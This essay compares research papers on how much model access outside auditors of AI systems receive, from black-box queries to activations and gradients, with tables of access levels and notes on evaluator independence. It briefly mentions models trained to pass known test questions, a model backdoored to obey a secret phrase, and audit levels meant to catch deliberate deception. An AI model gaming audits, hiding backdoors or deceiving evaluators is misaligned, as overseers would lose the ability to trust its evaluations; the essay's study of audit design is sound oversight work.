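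New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring software. Its rules require enough data for statistical significance but don't specify whether auditors should presume that an employer complies. The paper points out that if they do, employers have a reason to release as little data as possible. Presuming noncompliance instead gives employers a reason to release more.

The paper goes too far when it says black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to a system's behaviour in practice, because a developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well. The paper itself leaves for future work how to ensure that the evidence reflects the deployed system.

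The paper disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest. It concedes that black-box access isn't always sufficient, and they agree that queries are useful. They say that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions, and the paper's statistical method requires auditors to state such assumptions, such as which inputs people will send. If 3,000 prompts drawn from ordinary use produce no failure, the failure rate for such prompts is probably below 0.1%. But this result is almost no evidence about whether someone trained the model to obey a secret phrase.

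*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts the training procedure as part of white-box access and describes this procedure as arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial system. The paper's concern about broad access therefore applies less to an auditor who only reads the hidden states of a finished model.

The two papers disagree about whether an audit should ignore how a system works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts this as an advantage, because the same test can then be used on many systems and still works when their design changes. Casper and colleagues object that such a test can't trace a fault to its cause, and that retraining a model on the failed examples may leave the cause in place. The test seems sufficient for checking compliance with a law about hiring rates. It is much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden dangerous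 ability, because a single rare input may disprove that claim.

A low overall error rate doesn't show whether the software made a mistake in a particular rejected applicant's case, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* acknowledges. Deeper access for an auditor would help her only if the auditor examined her application.

### What outside evaluators get

Two papers from January 2026 propose levels of access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues cover tests for dangerous capabilities, and *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, covers audits of whole companies.

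| Model access | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | AL1: prompts, reasoning traces, versions without safety training; at least 20 working days | AAL-1: similar access plus logits; weeks to a few months |
| Grey-box | AL2: also log-probabilities and fine-tuning; at least 20 working days | AAL-2: also safety documents and staff interviews; months |
| White-box | AL3: also reading and changing activations, and gradients; more than 20 working days | AAL-3: all models and internal decisions; several years |
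| Continuous verification | – | AAL-4: checks designed to catch deliberate deception |

If an audit report mentions only "black-box access", readers therefore can't tell whether the auditors had access to logits. Casper and colleagues ask auditors to disclose exactly what access they had.

Charnock and colleagues relate their levels to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. On their reading, AL1 is the minimum. It would exclude logits and activations but include reasoning traces, because the Code requires them when outsiders monitor a model after its release. Access to log-probabilities would count as state of the art, and access to activations would go beyond that. They acknowledge that the Code is open to other interpretations.

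Their "state of the art" for log-probabilities refers to access that OpenAI offered in 2023. OpenAI's most capable models no longer return log-probabilities to customers. If the standard depends on what companies currently provide, it can fall when they provide less.

In practice, evaluators often get less than AL1. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the Code considers 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. They also found that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence that such access uncovers more harmful behaviour comes from open models.

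Brundage and colleagues describe the published trials with the deepest access they knew of, which involved the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research. Across these trials, evaluators had access to reasoning traces, models without safety training, some internal documents, one staff interview and companies' written assurances. None of this included hidden states or gradients. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a system that protects both the model and the evaluator's questions by processing them in a sealed part of the hardware, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

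Evaluators can't always be sure which model they are testing. Brundage and colleagues report that some providers with overloaded servers switched to weaker or compressed versions without telling the evaluators, and that others updated a model midway through an evaluation. At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. The method of Finlayson and colleagues could provide such a signature if auditors received enough log-probabilities.

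Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible because existing contracts and interfaces can contain most of the risk. Their view seems right for fine-tuning and log-probabilities, which companies have already offered to outsiders.

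Deeper access to one model can still give a misleading picture of the company. An auditor might examine every layer of a chatbot and miss an internal model with fewer safeguards, or poor security around the stored weights. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to also see decision records and how the company uses computing power. If a company refuses access without good reason, they think auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion. Like the reversed presumption in the hiring example, this penalises secrecy.

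Access is also of little use if the auditor is too dependent on the company to report bad news. Evaluators currently rely on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Brundage and colleagues compare this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which the energy company Enron paid $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before Enron collapsed. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to make progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models in which companies don't directly pay their own auditors.
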